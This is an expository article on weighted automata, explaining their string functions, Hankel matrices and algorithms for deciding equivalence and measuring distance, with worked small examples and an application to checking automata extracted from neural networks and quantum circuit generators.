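# Equivalence tests and distances for weighted automata, and their use in comparing an extracted automaton with a neural network

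## What is a weighted automaton, and why compare one with a neural network?

A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine that assigns a number to every string of symbols, whereas an ordinary finite-state machine only accepts or rejects each string. The number can be the string's probability, its cost, or a count of the ways to produce it. The theory goes back to work by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger and Michael Rabin in the 1960s. Probabilistic versions are now used in automated verification, natural-language processing and machine learning (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013, *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-Weighted Automata*).

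Given two such machines, we can ask whether they compute the same number on every string and, if not, how far apart they are. Both questions predate modern neural networks. They gained a new use when researchers began building automata to imitate trained networks, because an imitation doesn't help much unless we can tell how closely it follows the original.

### The value of a string

Take a finite alphabet. A weighted automaton with n states has an initial vector α of n weights, a final vector β of n weights and, for each symbol x, an n-by-n transition matrix M(x). The entry of M(x) in row i and column j is the weight of the step from state i to state j on that symbol. The value of a string x₁x₂…xₜ is the product

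α M(x₁) M(x₂) … M(xₜ) β,

where α is a row and β a column. The empty string has the value αβ. The resulting map from strings to numbers is the automaton's string function.

*Links between probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models* (Dupont, Denis and Esposito, 2005) gives a two-state example over the letters a and b. The initial vector α is (0.4, 0.6) and the final vector β is (0.1, 0.5). The matrix M(a) has rows (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0), and M(b) has rows (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.1). Multiplying α by M(b) gives (0, 0.14), and multiplying that by β gives 0.07, the value of the string b. The string ab has the value 0.042 and ba only 0.0056, because matrices do not commute in general and the order of the symbols therefore matters.

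Multiplying the matrices out entry by entry gives the string's value as a sum over paths. A path for a string consists of a starting state and a next state for each symbol. Its weight is the product of the initial weight, the transition weights along the way and the final weight, and the string's value is the sum of the weights of all its paths. For the string b in the example, two of the four paths have nonzero weight, 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04 and 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, which again add up to 0.07. Paths are easier to think about, but the matrix product is a more efficient way to compute the value, because a string of t symbols has n^(t+1) paths, while the matrix product takes t multiplications of a vector by a matrix and a final product with β.

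If the alphabet has only the letter a, the strings are the empty string, a, aa and so on, so a string function is a sequence of numbers. The following four automata use this alphabet and are small enough to check by hand.

| Automaton | Initial vector | Transition weights on a | Final vector | Value of a^n | Sum over all strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2)^(n+1) | 1 |
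| B | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | (2/3)(1/3)^n | 1 |
| C | (1/2, 1/2) | all four are 1/4 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2)^(n+1) | 1 |
| D | (1, 0) | 1/2 from the first state to the second, the rest 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2, 1/4, then 0 for ever | 3/4 |

The string a^n has 2^(n+1) paths through C, each with weight 1/2 × (1/4)^n × 1/2 = (1/4)^(n+1), so its total weight is (1/2)^(n+1). C therefore computes the same string function as A but has twice as many states.

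### Weights that are not ordinary numbers

The path description needs only two operations, one to combine weights along a path and one to combine the results across paths. A semiring is a set with two such operations, called multiplication and addition. Addition is associative and commutative, with neutral element 0. Multiplication is associative, with neutral element 1, and it distributes over addition, which is why the matrix product and the sum over paths agree. A semiring need not have subtraction or division. Bertram, Luckhardt and Silva (2026) work with general semirings in *General semiring conditions for weighted L*, termination*. Three semirings cover most of what follows.

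| Semiring | Along a path | Across paths | Value of a string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real numbers | multiply | add | total weight of its paths |
| True/false | and | or | whether it has an accepting path |
| Min-plus (numbers and infinity) | add | take the minimum | cost of its cheapest path |

A weighted automaton with true/false weights is a nondeterministic finite automaton, as *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) notes. In the min-plus (or tropical) semiring, a string's value is the smallest weight of any of its paths, so a string with two paths of weight 4 and 3 has the value 3. Unlike these two semirings, the real numbers form a field, which means that one can also subtract, and divide by anything but zero. One can therefore subtract one string function from another and apply linear algebra to the difference. Weights are real numbers from here on unless stated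 otherwise.

### Probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models

A probabilistic automaton is a weighted automaton whose string function is a probability distribution over finite strings, meaning its values are nonnegative and sum to one. Lacroce, Balle and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata*, use the same condition and call such machines generative probabilistic automata. A, B and C meet this condition, but D does not, because its values sum to only 3/4. Dupont and colleagues call a function like D's a semi-distribution, meaning its values lie in [0, 1] and sum to at most one.

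Many authors impose a stricter condition. The initial weights must sum to one, and at every state the weights of all outgoing transitions plus the final weight must sum to one. One can then generate a string step by step, choosing at each state whether to stop or which transition to take. C meets this condition, with 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 at both states. When all weights are non-negative, the condition guarantees a distribution if the machine can eventually stop from every state it can reach.

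The converse fails, because the values can form a distribution even when some state's outgoing and final weights do not sum to 1. Bertram and colleagues give the example of a two-state machine with initial vector (1, 0), transition rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/2), and final vector (0, 1). The string a^n has n paths of nonzero weight, one for each step at which the machine can switch from the first state to the second, and each path has weight (1/2)^n. The string's value is therefore n/2^n, and the sum over all strings is 2. Halving the initial vector turns the values into a distribution, but the second state's outgoing and final weights still sum to 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata* (Agarwal and Thakkar, 2026) gives a general repair. For each state q, let d(q) be the sum of the values of all strings when the machine starts in q. The repair multiplies each transition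 weight from q to q′ by d(q′)/d(q), divides each final weight by d(q), and multiplies each initial weight by d(q) over the overall sum. The d factors cancel along any path, so each string's value is simply divided by the overall sum. In the example both d's are 2, so the transitions stay the same, the final weight drops from 1 to 1/2, and each state's outgoing and final weights sum to 1. Agarwal and Thakkar prove that the repair adds no states and works for every automaton with non-negative weights and a finite sum, once useless states have been removed.

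If weights can be negative, an automaton may not define a probability distribution even when the outgoing and final weights at each state sum to one. Agarwal and Thakkar give a counterexample with one state, which has initial weight 1, a loop of weight 2 and final weight −1. The loop and final weights sum to one, but the values of its strings are −1, −2, −4 and so on.

A hidden Markov model, a close relative, moves at random through states that the observer cannot see and emits a symbol at each one. In its usual form it never stops, so it gives a separate distribution over the strings of each length. Dupont and colleagues show that automata without final weights do the same, and that each kind of model can be translated exactly into the other. With stopping probabilities added, both give distributions over all finite strings, again provided that stopping stays possible. A hidden Markov model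 with n states becomes an automaton with n states. Converting an n-state automaton into a hidden Markov model may require more states, but n times the size of the alphabet is enough. Complexity results for one kind of model therefore carry over to the other.

The term "probabilistic automaton" also refers to a different machine, introduced by Rabin, that reads a given string and moves at random in response to it. The value it assigns to the string is the probability that it accepts. *Algebraic Language Theory with Effects* (2024) calls these automata reactive, as opposed to generative. Their acceptance probabilities need not sum to one over all strings, since a reactive automaton can accept every string with certainty.

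Whether an automaton is deterministic or unambiguous will matter for the algorithms. An automaton is deterministic if it has a single initial state and each symbol allows at most one transition out of each state. It is unambiguous if each string has at most one accepting path, so every deterministic automaton is unambiguous. Ambiguous automata can compute some distributions that unambiguous ones cannot. One example has two states, each with a transition only to itself, and starts in either with probability 1/2. One state repeats with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6, and the other repeats with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.8. After n letters, the probability that the next step is to stop is 0.6 + 0.2/(1 + 2^n), which differs for every n. In a deterministic automaton, that probability depends only on the current state, so it can take only finitely many values.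 Dupont and colleagues conclude that no deterministic automaton computes this distribution, and they use a separate argument to show that no unambiguous one does either.

### Equivalence and distance

Two automata are equivalent if they compute the same number on every string. A and C are equivalent. A and D agree on the empty string and on a, but differ on aa, where A gives 1/8 and D gives 0.

Equivalence cannot be settled by trying every string, because there are infinitely many, and it is not obvious that any other procedure will work. A question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Equivalence is decidable for automata with rational weights, and a fast algorithm exists that needs only strings of bounded length. It is undecidable for nondeterministic min-plus automata but decidable for deterministic ones, as *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is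 Decidable* (2025) notes.

An equivalence test detects any difference between two automata, however small. Changing A's transition weight to 0.501 and its final weight to 0.499 gives an automaton that is not equivalent to A, although no string's value changes by more than 0.001. B is also not equivalent to A, but its value on the empty string differs from A's by 1/6. A distance distinguishes these cases by measuring the size of the difference. The Lp distance between two string functions f and g is the p-th root of the sum of |f(w) − g(w)|^p over all strings w. For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute differences. For p infinite it is the largest difference on any one string, which is 1/6 between A and B and 1/8 between A and D. For two probability distributions, half the L1 distance is the total variation distance, which is also the largest difference in probability that they give to any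 set of strings.

Each of these distances is zero exactly when the two functions are equal, so an algorithm that computes one of them exactly also decides equivalence. No such algorithm can exist where equivalence is undecidable. But a distance can be hard to compute even when equivalence is easy to decide, as with some distances between probabilistic automata.

All of these distances compare the machines' string functions and ignore their weights. Lacroce and colleagues prefer this because it extends to models other than automata. It is hard to see how one could compare the weights instead. The distance between A and C is zero, but they have different numbers of states, so their weights cannot be matched one to one.

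### The Hankel matrix

The smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute a string function is the rank of the function's Hankel matrix. This infinite matrix has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and the entry at p and s is the function's value on the joined string ps. For A, the row of the empty prefix is (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and each later row is half the one above, so all the rows are multiples of the first and the rank is 1. For D, the first two rows are (1/2, 1/4, 0, …) and (1/4, 0, 0, …) and the rest are zero, so the rank is 2.

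Carlyle and Paz proved in 1971, and Michel Fliess in a sharper form in 1974, that a real-valued string function has a weighted automaton if and only if its Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that this rank is the smallest possible number of states. D therefore needs at least two states, and C has one more than it needs.

Half of the proof is short, and it shows that an automaton with n states has a Hankel matrix of rank at most n. When a string is split into a prefix p and a suffix s, its value is the product of the row vector αM(p), which depends only on p, and the column vector M(s)β, which depends only on s. Here M(p) is the product of the matrices of p's symbols. Both vectors have n entries, so the Hankel matrix is the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, which bounds its rank by n.

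For the other half, we build an automaton from the matrix, which *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) calls the Hankel automaton. Its states are rows of the matrix chosen to form a basis of the row space. If p is the prefix of a basis row, then the row of pa is a linear combination of basis rows, and the coefficients are the weights of the transitions on a from p's state. The final weight of a state is its row's entry in the empty string's column, and the initial vector holds the coefficients that express the empty prefix's row in the basis. For D's function, the two nonzero rows are the states, the transition from the first to the second has weight 1, and the final weights are 1/2 and 1/4. These weights differ from those in the table above, but both automata compute the same function. Smallest automata for the same function differ only by a change of basis,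 which here rescales the second state.

The theorem gives the smallest size of an automaton with arbitrary real weights, including negative ones, so it does not give the smallest size when all weights must be probabilities. *Weighted automata and matrix factorisations* (Fijalkow, 2019) discusses what might replace it in that case. A second limit is that definitions of rank that agree over a field no longer agree over a general semiring, as *Feasability of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2023) observes.

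Even a simple distribution can have a Hankel matrix of infinite rank. Dupont and colleagues mention the distribution that gives a^n the probability 1/(e·n!). If its Hankel matrix had finite rank, each probability from some point on would be the same linear combination of a fixed number of preceding ones. Such a sequence cannot shrink faster than every geometric sequence unless it reaches zero, but 1/(e·n!) shrinks that fast and is never zero. Therefore no weighted automaton of any size computes this distribution exactly, though many come close.

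### Networks as string functions

A neural network that serves as a language model also assigns a number to every string. In a recurrent network, a vector of hidden units holds what the network retains of the symbols so far. For each new symbol, the network multiplies this vector by a matrix, adds a vector specific to that symbol, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. It then uses the hidden vector to compute a probability for every possible next symbol, including an end-of-string marker. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, define the value of a string as the product of the probabilities that the network gives to each of its symbols in turn and to the end marker. If a network over the single letter a always gave probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end marker, it would assign (1/2)^(n+1)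 to a string of n letters and so be equivalent to A, regardless of how its hidden units behaved.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, describe a recurrent network more abstractly, by a starting vector, an update function and an output function. A weighted automaton is the special case in which the update for each symbol and the output are both linear. The rank theorem does not cover nonlinear networks.

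A transformer, the design behind current large language models, has no running state of fixed size. At each position it computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position so far, and averages the value vectors of those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Agarwal and colleagues define a one-layer transformer in this way, with an output function that turns the average at the last position into a number. This transformer therefore assigns a number to each string, as a weighted automaton does, so equivalence and distance make sense between the two just as they do between two automata.

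A language model is consistent if its probabilities over all finite strings sum to one, but a neural network used as a language model need not be consistent. Suppose a model over the single letter a stops with probability 1/(n+2)² after generating n letters, and otherwise generates another a. Its next-symbol probabilities are valid at every step, and it always has some chance of stopping. Yet with probability 1/2 it never stops, so the probabilities of its finite strings sum to only 1/2.

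### Extraction

Extraction means building an automaton that imitates a trained network. Marzouk and de la Higuera trace the practice to the early 1990s, when researchers grouped the hidden vectors of small recurrent networks into clusters and treated each cluster as a state. Later methods query the network as a black box or factor a finite block of its Hankel matrix. The motive for all these methods is much the same. A network stores information in continuous vectors that people find hard to interpret, and in areas such as security and health a system may need a formal specification before it can be approved. An automaton has a finite list of states and transitions that people can inspect, and existing algorithms can minimise it, combine it with other automata and check its properties.

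All of that applies to the automaton, but people use the network. Suppose a network computes the same function as A, and an extraction method that tests only the empty string and the string a returns D. D matches the network exactly on both strings. One could then correctly prove that D never produces a string of two or more letters, but the network would still produce such strings a quarter of the time.

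If we know the distance between an automaton and a network, we can use the automaton to draw conclusions about the network. Suppose both define probability distributions, and the total variation distance between them is at most 0.01. Then any set of strings to which the automaton gives probability p has a probability between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01 under the network. For this purpose, Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test of closeness as a "certificate of abstraction", which the automaton should pass before anyone uses it to reason about the network. Marzouk and de la Higuera likewise hold that judging how well a finite-state model approximates a network requires first asking whether equivalence is decidable and distances are computable for such a pair.

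## How does an algorithm decide whether two weighted automata are equivalent?

When the weights come from a field, a fast method based almost entirely on linear algebra can decide equivalence. It merges the two automata into one, then uses the values of a few short strings to determine whether the values of all other strings are zero. Weights in this section are rational numbers unless stated otherwise, because a computer can store them exactly.

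### The difference automaton

Suppose the first automaton has m states, initial vector α₁, transition matrices M₁(x) and final vector β₁, and the second has n states with α₂, M₂(x) and β₂. Their difference automaton has m + n states. Its initial vector is (α₁, −α₂), and its final vector is β₁ stacked on β₂. Its matrix for a symbol x has M₁(x) and M₂(x) as diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. No transitions connect the two original automata, so the value of a string w is f₁(w) − f₂(w), where f₁ and f₂ are the functions they compute. The two automata are equivalent exactly when this value is zero for every string.

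An algorithm can't establish that two automata differ just by finding a path of nonzero weight in their difference automaton because, as Kiefer and colleagues point out, positive and negative paths can cancel. In the difference automaton of A and C, the string a has one path of weight 1/4 through A and four paths of weight −1/16 through C, so its value is zero.

### Why short strings are enough

If two automata with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most m + n − 1. To prove this, let N = m + n, and let α, M and β belong to the difference automaton. After reading a string w, this automaton has the row vector v(w) = αM(w), with N entries, and it gives w the value v(w)β. Reading another symbol x multiplies the vector by M(x). So if v(w) is a linear combination of the vectors of some other strings, then v(wx) is the same combination of the vectors of those strings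 with x appended.

Let Vₖ be the space spanned by the vectors of all strings of length at most k, so that each space contains the one before. If Vₖ₊₁ equals Vₖ for some k, the spaces never grow again. In that case, the vector of every string of length k + 1 is a linear combination of vectors of strings of length at most k. Appending a symbol applies a linear map to a string's vector, so the vector of every string of length k + 2 is a combination of vectors of strings of length at most k + 1. Vₖ₊₂ therefore equals Vₖ₊₁, and the same argument applies to every later space.

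Until then, its dimension rises by at least one at each step. The dimension starts at 1 (unless α is zero, in which case every string has the value zero) and cannot exceed N, so it stops growing by the time the strings reach length N − 1. If the two automata agree on all strings up to that length, then v(w)β is zero for each such string w. It is therefore zero for every linear combination of the vectors v(w), and these combinations include the vectors of all longer strings.

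No smaller bound in terms of m + n holds in general. D keeps A's first two values and is zero on all longer strings, which takes two states. Similarly, an automaton that keeps A's first k values and is zero afterward needs k states. It first differs from A on the string of k letters. Since A has one state, the bound m + n − 1 is 1 + k − 1 = k, exactly the length of that string.

An algorithm can use the bound directly by comparing the two automata's values on every string of length at most N − 1. Textbooks by Azaria Paz and Samuel Eilenberg described this method in the 1970s, according to *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*. The method takes exponential time. With two letters and 40 states in total, it has to check 2⁴⁰ − 1 strings, or about a trillion.

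### Building a basis

Most of those strings are redundant, because their vectors are combinations of vectors already computed. The idea of working with a basis goes back to Schützenberger's *On the Definition of a Family of Automata* (1961), though that paper did not spell out a polynomial-time procedure. Tzeng gave one in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for the Equivalence of Probabilistic Automata* (1992). In its usual form, the procedure runs on the difference automaton as follows.

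1. Put the initial vector α, labelled with the empty string, into the basis and into a queue. If α is zero, stop and answer "equivalent".
2. Take the first vector v off the queue, with its label w. For each symbol x, compute vM(x), which is the vector of the string wx.
3. If vM(x) is a linear combination of the basis vectors, discard it. Otherwise, add it to the basis and to the end of the queue, with the label wx.
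4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. Then multiply each basis vector by β. If every product is zero, the automata are equivalent. If not, the label of any vector with a nonzero product is a string on which they differ.

The algorithm searches the tree of all strings and cuts off a branch whenever its vector is a linear combination of earlier ones. This is safe because, as the proof showed, every vector further along the branch is a combination of vectors that the search reaches elsewhere. The basis never holds more than N vectors, so the search computes at most N extensions for each symbol. For the 40-state example with two letters, that is at most 80 vectors instead of a trillion strings. The queue takes shorter strings first, so the first label with a nonzero product is a shortest counterexample.

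The difference automaton for A and C has the initial vector (1, −1/2, −1/2). Reading a gives (1/2, −1/4, −1/4), which is half the initial vector, so the algorithm discards it and the queue is empty. The initial vector is therefore the only basis vector. Its product with the final vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so A and C are equivalent.

A and D take longer.

| String | Vector | Depends on the vectors above it? | Value |
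| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | (1, −1, 0) | – | 0 |
| a | (1/2, 0, −1/2) | no | 0 |
| aa | (1/4, 0, 0) | no | 1/8 |
| aaa | (1/8, 0, 0) | yes, half the vector of aa | not needed |

The algorithm returns aa. Because A has one state and D has two, a shortest counterexample has length at most 2, and aa has that length.

### How long it takes

Step 3 takes nearly all the running time. For an alphabet of s symbols, the search makes up to sN checks for linear dependence. If each check solves a new system of equations by Gaussian elimination, it takes about N³ arithmetic operations, for a total of sN⁴, which is the running time of Tzeng's algorithm. If the algorithm instead keeps its basis in echelon form, it can check a new vector with a single round of elimination, which takes N² operations. This lowers the total to sN³. For two automata with about 600 states each, this change reduces the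 number of operations by a factor of roughly 1,200.

Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi, in *On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, reached the cubic bound differently, by using Schützenberger's procedure to reduce the difference automaton to its smallest form. The two original automata are equivalent exactly when no states remain. They remark that Tzeng's technique is closely related to Schützenberger's, which Tzeng apparently didn't know. Others found the cubic bound independently, and an abstract from 2002 suggests that some people knew it already.

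These counts treat each addition or multiplication as one step. With exact fractions, the steps get slower as the strings get longer. For example, A's value on a string of t letters has the denominator 2^(t+1). The running time is still polynomial, but the growing numbers are one reason practical programs use floating-point numbers or, as in the quantum computing example below, remainders modulo a prime.

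The argument uses subtraction to form the difference and division to express one vector through others, so it works over any field. It fails for min-plus weights, for which Fijalkow (2019), in *A polynomial time algorithm for the equivalence problem of weighted automata*, notes that equivalence is undecidable. With true/false weights, which give nondeterministic finite automata, equivalence is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Chistikov, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Weighted Automata*, contrast this case with automata over the field with two elements, which accept a string when the number of its accepting paths is odd. The two kinds of automata can have the same transition diagram and differ only in how they combine paths, but the basis algorithm works for the second kind.

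The algorithm also works for counting paths. The natural numbers don't form a field, but they are contained in the rationals, which do, so the algorithm can decide whether two nondeterministic automata have the same number of accepting paths for every string. An unambiguous automaton has one accepting path for each string it accepts and none for any other string. Two unambiguous automata therefore accept the same strings exactly when their path counts agree, so testing their equivalence avoids the PSPACE-hardness of the general nondeterministic case.

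### Finding the smallest automaton

The same search minimises an automaton. When it is run on a single automaton, the resulting basis vectors form the rows of a matrix F. Multiplying a basis vector by M(x) gives a linear combination of basis vectors, so there is a matrix M′(x) with FM(x) = M′(x)F. The reduced automaton has one state for each row of F and the transition matrices M′(x). Its initial vector α′ satisfies α′F = α, and its final vector is Fβ. In the product that gives the reduced automaton's value for a string, replacing M′(x)F with FM(x) at each symbol moves F from right to left until α′F becomes α, so both automata give the string the same value.

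For C, the initial vector is (1/2, 1/2) and reading a halves it, so F has the single row (1/2, 1/2). The reduced automaton has transition weight 1/2, initial weight 1, and final weight 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so it is the same as A.

This pass removes directions that the automaton never reaches, but it can leave reachable states that have the same futures. For example, a machine might start in one state, move to a second with weight 1/2 and then stay there with weight 1/2, with final weight 1/2 at both. It computes A's function, but its reachable vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1/2) are independent, so the forward pass keeps both states. A second pass searches backward from the final vector, multiplying by the transition matrices on the left. Here the final column (1/2, 1/2) becomes (1/4, 1/4), which is half of it, so one state is enough. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* proves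 that one pass in each direction, in either order, yields an automaton with the fewest possible states. The running time is again cubic. By contrast, minimising nondeterministic finite automata is PSPACE-hard.

Minimisation also tightens the bound on the length of the shortest counterexample. Removing superfluous states doesn't change the string function an automaton computes, so m and n can be the smallest numbers of states needed to compute the two functions, which are the ranks of their Hankel matrices. If the two automata disagree, they do so on some string shorter than the sum of those ranks, however many states they have.

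### Testing with random numbers

A faster test can err, but only in one direction. In *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*, Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues assign a variable to each pair of symbol and position. The string ab then corresponds to the product of the variables for "a in first place" and "b in second place". Multiplying each string's product by the string's value in the difference automaton, and adding the results over all strings of length at most N − 1, gives a polynomial in which different strings contribute different terms. By the bound on counterexamples, it is the zero polynomial exactly when the two automata are equivalent.

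An algorithm can test whether a polynomial is zero by evaluating it at random numbers. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree d evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S| if each variable takes a random value from a finite set S. If the values are integers from 1 to KN, the probability of missing a difference is less than 1/K. Repeating the test with new random numbers reduces this probability further. The error is one-sided, since a nonzero result proves that the automata differ.

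The test can wrongly report two different automata as equivalent. Suppose one automaton gives probability 1 to the string "a" and the other gives probability 1 to the string "b". The polynomial is the variable for "a in first place" minus the variable for "b in first place", so it is zero whenever the two variables get the same random number. With values from 1 to 400, this happens on average once in 400 runs.

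The polynomial has exponentially many terms, but the algorithm can evaluate it without writing them out. For each position, it adds up the transition matrices of all symbols, each multiplied by its random number. It starts with the vector β, multiplies it by these combined matrices one at a time, and after each step multiplies the result by α. If the product is nonzero after i steps, the automata differ on some string of length i. The algorithm doesn't need to maintain a basis or check for linear dependence. Its running time is proportional to N times the number of nonzero transition weights, which is far below N³ when most weights are zero.

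Kiefer and his co-authors timed this random test against the deterministic one on Herman's protocol, in which processes in a ring toss coins to decide whether to keep or pass on tokens until only one token is left. They modelled the protocol in two ways that should be equivalent, with each round announced at its start in one model and at its end in the other. With 15 processes, the two automata had 612 and 613 states. The random test was 23 times as fast as the deterministic one when both worked backward from the final vectors, and four times as fast when both worked forward from the initial ones. Over all their test cases, they estimated that the random test was around ten times as fast.

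The random test can also produce a counterexample with little extra computation. Suppose the vector after i steps has a nonzero product with α. That vector is a sum with one term for each symbol, so at least one term must also have a nonzero product with α. The algorithm takes that term's symbol as the first letter, multiplies α by the symbol's matrix, and uses the vector from the step before to choose the second letter in the same way. It repeats this until it has i letters. The resulting string certainly has a nonzero value in the difference automaton.

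This construction finds one letter after another, so extra processors don't speed it up much. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) solves that problem with another random method, based on the isolating lemma. The method gives each combination of symbol and position a random whole-number score between 1 and 2sN, where s is again the size of the alphabet. A string's score is the sum over its letters. The lemma guarantees that, with probability at least 1/2, exactly one string has the lowest score among the strings on which the automata differ. The method then multiplies each string's value by x raised to the string's score, and adds up the results. When there is only one lowest-scoring string, the lowest power of x comes from that string alone, so no other term can cancel it. In the example of a and b, the sum is x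 to the score of a minus x to the score of b, which is zero only if the two scores are equal.

Changing the scores identifies the lone string one letter at a time. Raising the score for "b in third place" by 1 changes the lowest power exactly when the string's third letter is b. Separate processors can try all symbols and positions at once. With polynomially many processors, the whole procedure takes time polynomial in the logarithm of the input size. Tzeng's earlier deterministic parallel test decides whether the automata are equivalent but does not find a counterexample. In 2020 it was still unknown whether a deterministic algorithm could also find one that quickly in parallel. On an ordinary computer, the isolating method is slower than the other random test because it computes with polynomials instead of plain numbers.

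Random numbers also help when the weights are formulas. Kiefer and colleagues (2013) consider automata whose transitions carry a reward or cost, such as the time a step takes, and ask whether two of them give the same distribution of total cost for every string. They multiply the weight of a transition with cost k by tᵏ, which makes the weights polynomials in t and 1/t. These lie in a field, so the bound on counterexamples still holds, but exact linear algebra becomes slow when there are several kinds of cost. Replacing each t with a random number makes the weights ordinary numbers again. The paper applies this method to RSA encryption, where an attacker's chance of learning something from the running time depends on whether two such automata are equivalent.

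### Exactly how hard the problem is

Černý and Seppelt (2025), in *Homomorphism Indistinguishability, Multiplicity Automata Equivalence, and Polynomial Identity Testing*, proved that equivalence is complete for the complexity class C₌L. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that can be translated into the question of whether some integer matrix is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. The program doing the translation may use only an amount of memory logarithmic in the length of the input, which is enough for a few counters and pointers. "Complete" means that equivalence is in the class and that every question in the class can be translated in this way into a question about equivalence, so testing equivalence and testing singularity can each be translated into the other.

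The translation into matrices starts by squaring. From the difference automaton, one can build an automaton with N² states that gives each string the square of its former value. Its states are pairs of old states, and their weights multiply. Squares cannot cancel, so the original automata are equivalent exactly when the squares add up to zero over all strings of length at most N − 1. (Adding them over all strings gives the square of the L2 distance, which Cortes and colleagues mention as a slower test of equivalence.)

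Let p and q be the initial and final vectors of the squared automaton, and let T be the sum of its transition matrices over all symbols. The squares of all strings of length k then add up to pTᵏq. Černý and Seppelt express the total as a system of linear equations for unknown vectors y₀ to y₍N−1₎:

- y₀ = q,
- yₖ₊₁ = Tyₖ for each k from 0 to N − 2,
- p(y₀ + y₁ + … + y₍N−1₎) = 0.

The first two lines determine all the unknowns, and the third then holds exactly when the sum of squares is zero. There are N³ unknowns and N³ + 1 equations, so adding the right-hand sides as an extra column makes the coefficient matrix square. This square matrix is singular exactly when the system has a solution, and its determinant is minus the sum of squares. For A and D, the matrix has 28 rows. Its determinant is −1/64 because aa is the only string of length at most 2 on which A and D differ, and the difference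 is 1/8. For A and C, the determinant is 0. Multiplying each row by a common denominator of its entries makes all the entries integers.

The translation in the other direction starts with the problem of deciding whether given numbers are the coefficients of a given integer matrix's characteristic polynomial. Other researchers had shown that this problem is complete for C₌L. A second matrix whose characteristic polynomial has the given coefficients is easy to write down, so the task is to compare the characteristic polynomials of two matrices P and Q of the same size. They are equal exactly when Pᵏ and Qᵏ have the same trace for every k. The trace of Pᵏ is the total weight of all k-step walks that return to their starting point, and a weighted automaton over a single letter can compute it if its states record where the walk began. The polynomials are therefore equal exactly when the automata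 for P and Q are equivalent. Černý and Seppelt's proof uses the same fact about traces but goes through a series of graph problems, since graphs are their main subject.

The result improves on an earlier one by Tzeng, which placed equivalence in a possibly larger class, defined by computing determinants rather than only testing whether they are zero. The newer result also implies a parallel algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the logarithm of the input size. It does not show how far the cubic time bound for a single processor can be lowered.

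This holds only when the inputs are strings. If the automata read trees, equivalence is as hard as polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from additions, subtractions and multiplications is the zero polynomial. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a fast randomized algorithm for that problem too, but no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm was known when Černý and Seppelt wrote.

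### An example from quantum computing

*Parameterized equivalence checking of quantum circuit generators via weighted automata* (Chuklanov, 2026) uses the difference automaton to check programs that build a quantum circuit for any number of qubits, and that may also take a string of bits as input. People usually compare such a program with a reference at a few fixed sizes, which can miss errors. In one of Chuklanov's examples, an extra loop starts at the twenty-first qubit, so the faulty program matches the reference on every circuit with up to 20 qubits.

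A circuit on n qubits computes a matrix with 2ⁿ rows, and each entry is indexed by a string of input bits and a string of output bits. Chuklanov treats each qubit as a letter made up of its input bit, its output bit and its bit of the program's own input. A string of these letters picks out one entry of one circuit's matrix. For a class of programs made of fixed segments and simple loops, a single weighted automaton gives all the entries for every size above a computable threshold. The method compares smaller circuits directly, and for larger ones it tests whether the difference of the two programs' automata is zero on every string.

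The test computes modulo prime numbers to keep the numbers short. A nonzero number can be zero modulo a prime, as 34 is modulo 17, so an "equal" answer sometimes comes with a computed bound on the probability of error. A "not equal" answer always comes with a counterexample. The method reached a conclusion on 1,876 of 2,200 pairs of programs, and every conclusion was correct. It found 139 of the 172 errors that appear only above 20 qubits. It also confirmed 444 of the 483 pairs that are equal at every size, typically in about 0.3 seconds. But it applies only to a narrow class of programs, which excludes the quantum Fourier transform and covers only two of the 36 generators in a standard benchmark collection.

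### Rounded weights

Exact tests suit quantum circuits because their gate weights are known exactly. A learned automaton has weights estimated from data and stored to a limited number of digits. Rounding even one of them can make two equivalent automata inequivalent, and the test's answer does not depend on the size of the change. For example, if only B's transition weight of 1/3 changes, comparing the new automaton with the original returns the same counterexample, a, whether the new weight is 0.333 or 0.9.

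The difference on the counterexample is only a lower bound on the largest difference. Suppose one distribution gives the empty string probability 0.000001 and the string a all the rest, while another gives the string b probability 1. The algorithm can return the empty string, where the two probabilities differ by only 0.000001. But no string has positive probability under both distributions, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible.

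This matters for training as well as extraction. Cortes and colleagues observe that people often use the distance between the automata from successive rounds to judge whether a learning algorithm has converged. An equivalence test would not help there, because it would return "not equivalent" whenever the string function changed, however slightly.

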